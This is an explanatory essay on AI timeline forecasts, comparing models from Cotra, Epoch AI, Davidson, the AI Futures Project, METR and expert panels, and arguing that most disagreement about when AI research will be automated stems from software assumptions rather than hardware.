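The computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Higher spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of that growth on a logarithmic scale, and it also drove most of the growth in chip purchases.

### Models with separate inputs

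Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" still started from the brain, but it estimated the computing needed to train a comparable system rather than to run one. Her median date for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution was 2050. She assumed that computing power per dollar would double about every two and a half years. This was a good forecast, since Epoch AI estimates that doubling took 2.1 to 2.5 years up to 2021 and has taken 1.7 years since 2023. But she greatly underestimated progress in algorithms, expecting it to halve the computing needed for a task every two to three years. A threefold yearly improvement halves it in under eight months.

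Epoch AI later built a similar model, the Direct Approach, with more recent data. It replaced the brain comparison with scaling laws, which describe how AI performance improves with training. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the model's default settings give a median of 2036, 14 years earlier than Cotra's. The difference cannot come mainly from chips, because Cotra's hardware assumption was close to the measured trend.

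Tom Davidson's compute-centric model (2023) added the feedback loop by dividing software and hardware research into many tasks, which AI systems gradually take over as training runs grow. Chips in the model therefore improve faster when more research effort goes into them, rather than at a fixed rate. With Davidson's settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. Computing power and algorithmic efficiency then grew faster than he had assumed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that updating these inputs moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, which uses the same approach to training requirements, gives 2034 with its median settings.

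*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI research accelerating sharply during 2027. Its *Compute Forecast* assumed that the world's AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it 1.5-fold, so that the company's computing power would grow 3.4-fold. Actual growth seems to have been at least as fast, since Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Yet Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had reached only about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. A shortage of hardware is therefore unlikely to explain the slower progress.

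The group's newer AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, replaces comparisons with the brain with trends in what AI systems can do. It originally relied on METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. The model estimates when AI will automate all coding, then all AI research, and how quickly progress continues after that. With Lifland's median settings, it put full coding automation in December 2031, five years later than the group's earlier model. The group broke down the change as follows:

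| Change to the model | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour | About 1 year |
| Other parameters, mainly for the time horizon | About 1 year |

At most two of the five years come from computing power, and some of that reflects slower hiring. By comparison, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing a single parameter can move the model's date for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. That parameter, which is unrelated to chips, sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last.

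The group's forecasts also changed greatly even though its hardware inputs stayed the same. Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation was about 2030 in December 2025, mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and November 2027 in August 2026. Lifland's moved from mid-2032 to January 2030. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which gave the August forecast, still used the December projections for computing power, although Halstead had come to expect more investment.

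That forecast gave most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version, Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, which is a gain of 1 above normal speed. Full automation corresponds to a speed-up of 20, or a gain of 19, so the gain must double 4.2 times. At five months per doubling, this gives a date of May 2028. The calculation has no separate term for hardware, but the trend it extrapolates includes continued growth in computing power.

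### The disagreement in late 2026

Three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

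They inferred from METR's report that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. When they kept only the simulations that matched the speedup, the median date became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, so the revision depended on how much AI helps researchers, not on better chips, and it relied heavily on one uncertain measurement at one company.

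*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which hardware matters much more. In this model, the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve only through experiments, which also need compute. If compute growth halves, so does growth in the time horizon.

For example, in May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of about three hours with 80% success. Tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours, are 5.8 doublings away. AI would reach them in about two years if the task length it can handle doubles every four months, or in about four years if growth in computing power halves. But the forecasting model assumes that software alone won't drive an explosion, so it cannot be evidence against one.

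Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives two reasons to expect slower growth in computing power. Larger projects take longer to build, and investors facing costs of hundreds of billions of dollars will want to see returns before they commit more. By November 2026, training compute was still growing fivefold a year, and Epoch AI thought that the main trends could continue to 2030. Its figures for individual data centres suggest slower growth. The largest known AI data centre had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta planned one equivalent to 3.7 million by January 2028, an increase of only about 2.2-fold a year.

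These two camps disagree about whether software progress can keep accelerating on a limited supply of chips. The AI Futures Project was unsure in December 2025. In its median case, if the only improvement came from AI getting better at choosing and interpreting experiments, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. Each doubling took less time than the last in 38% of simulations. In the rest, an explosion also required better coding or more chips, so slower hardware progress could delay or stop it.

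Hardware could also make an explosion faster than the group's model suggests. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* leaves out AI systems that improve chip design and production. Halstead thinks that if they were included, the step from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts would be quite unlikely to take more than five years. Kokotajlo adds that if the software arrives late, companies may by then have so many chips that progress becomes extremely fast.

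Broader panels give much later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with an exceptional forecasting record) in 2047. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100, which both groups thought had an 80% chance of happening. Without that assumption, the experts' median is roughly 2058, based on interpolation between their published answers.

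Most of the gap between 2027 and 2050 probably has little to do with hardware. The institute asked about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much broader than AI research. For the forecast to come true, most of the panel would also have to agree that such AI exists. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, changing the description of human-level AI moved the median forecast from 2047 to 2116, a larger shift than any in the hardware calculation above.

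Hardware affects whether an AI meets the institute's definition, because the AI may cost at most five times as much as human labour. If the first capable system cost 100 times as much as human labour, its cost would have to fall 20-fold. That would take seven and a half years at the recent pace of improvement in AI chips. But the total cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has been falling five- to tenfold a year, mostly because of better software, and at that pace it would take less than two years.
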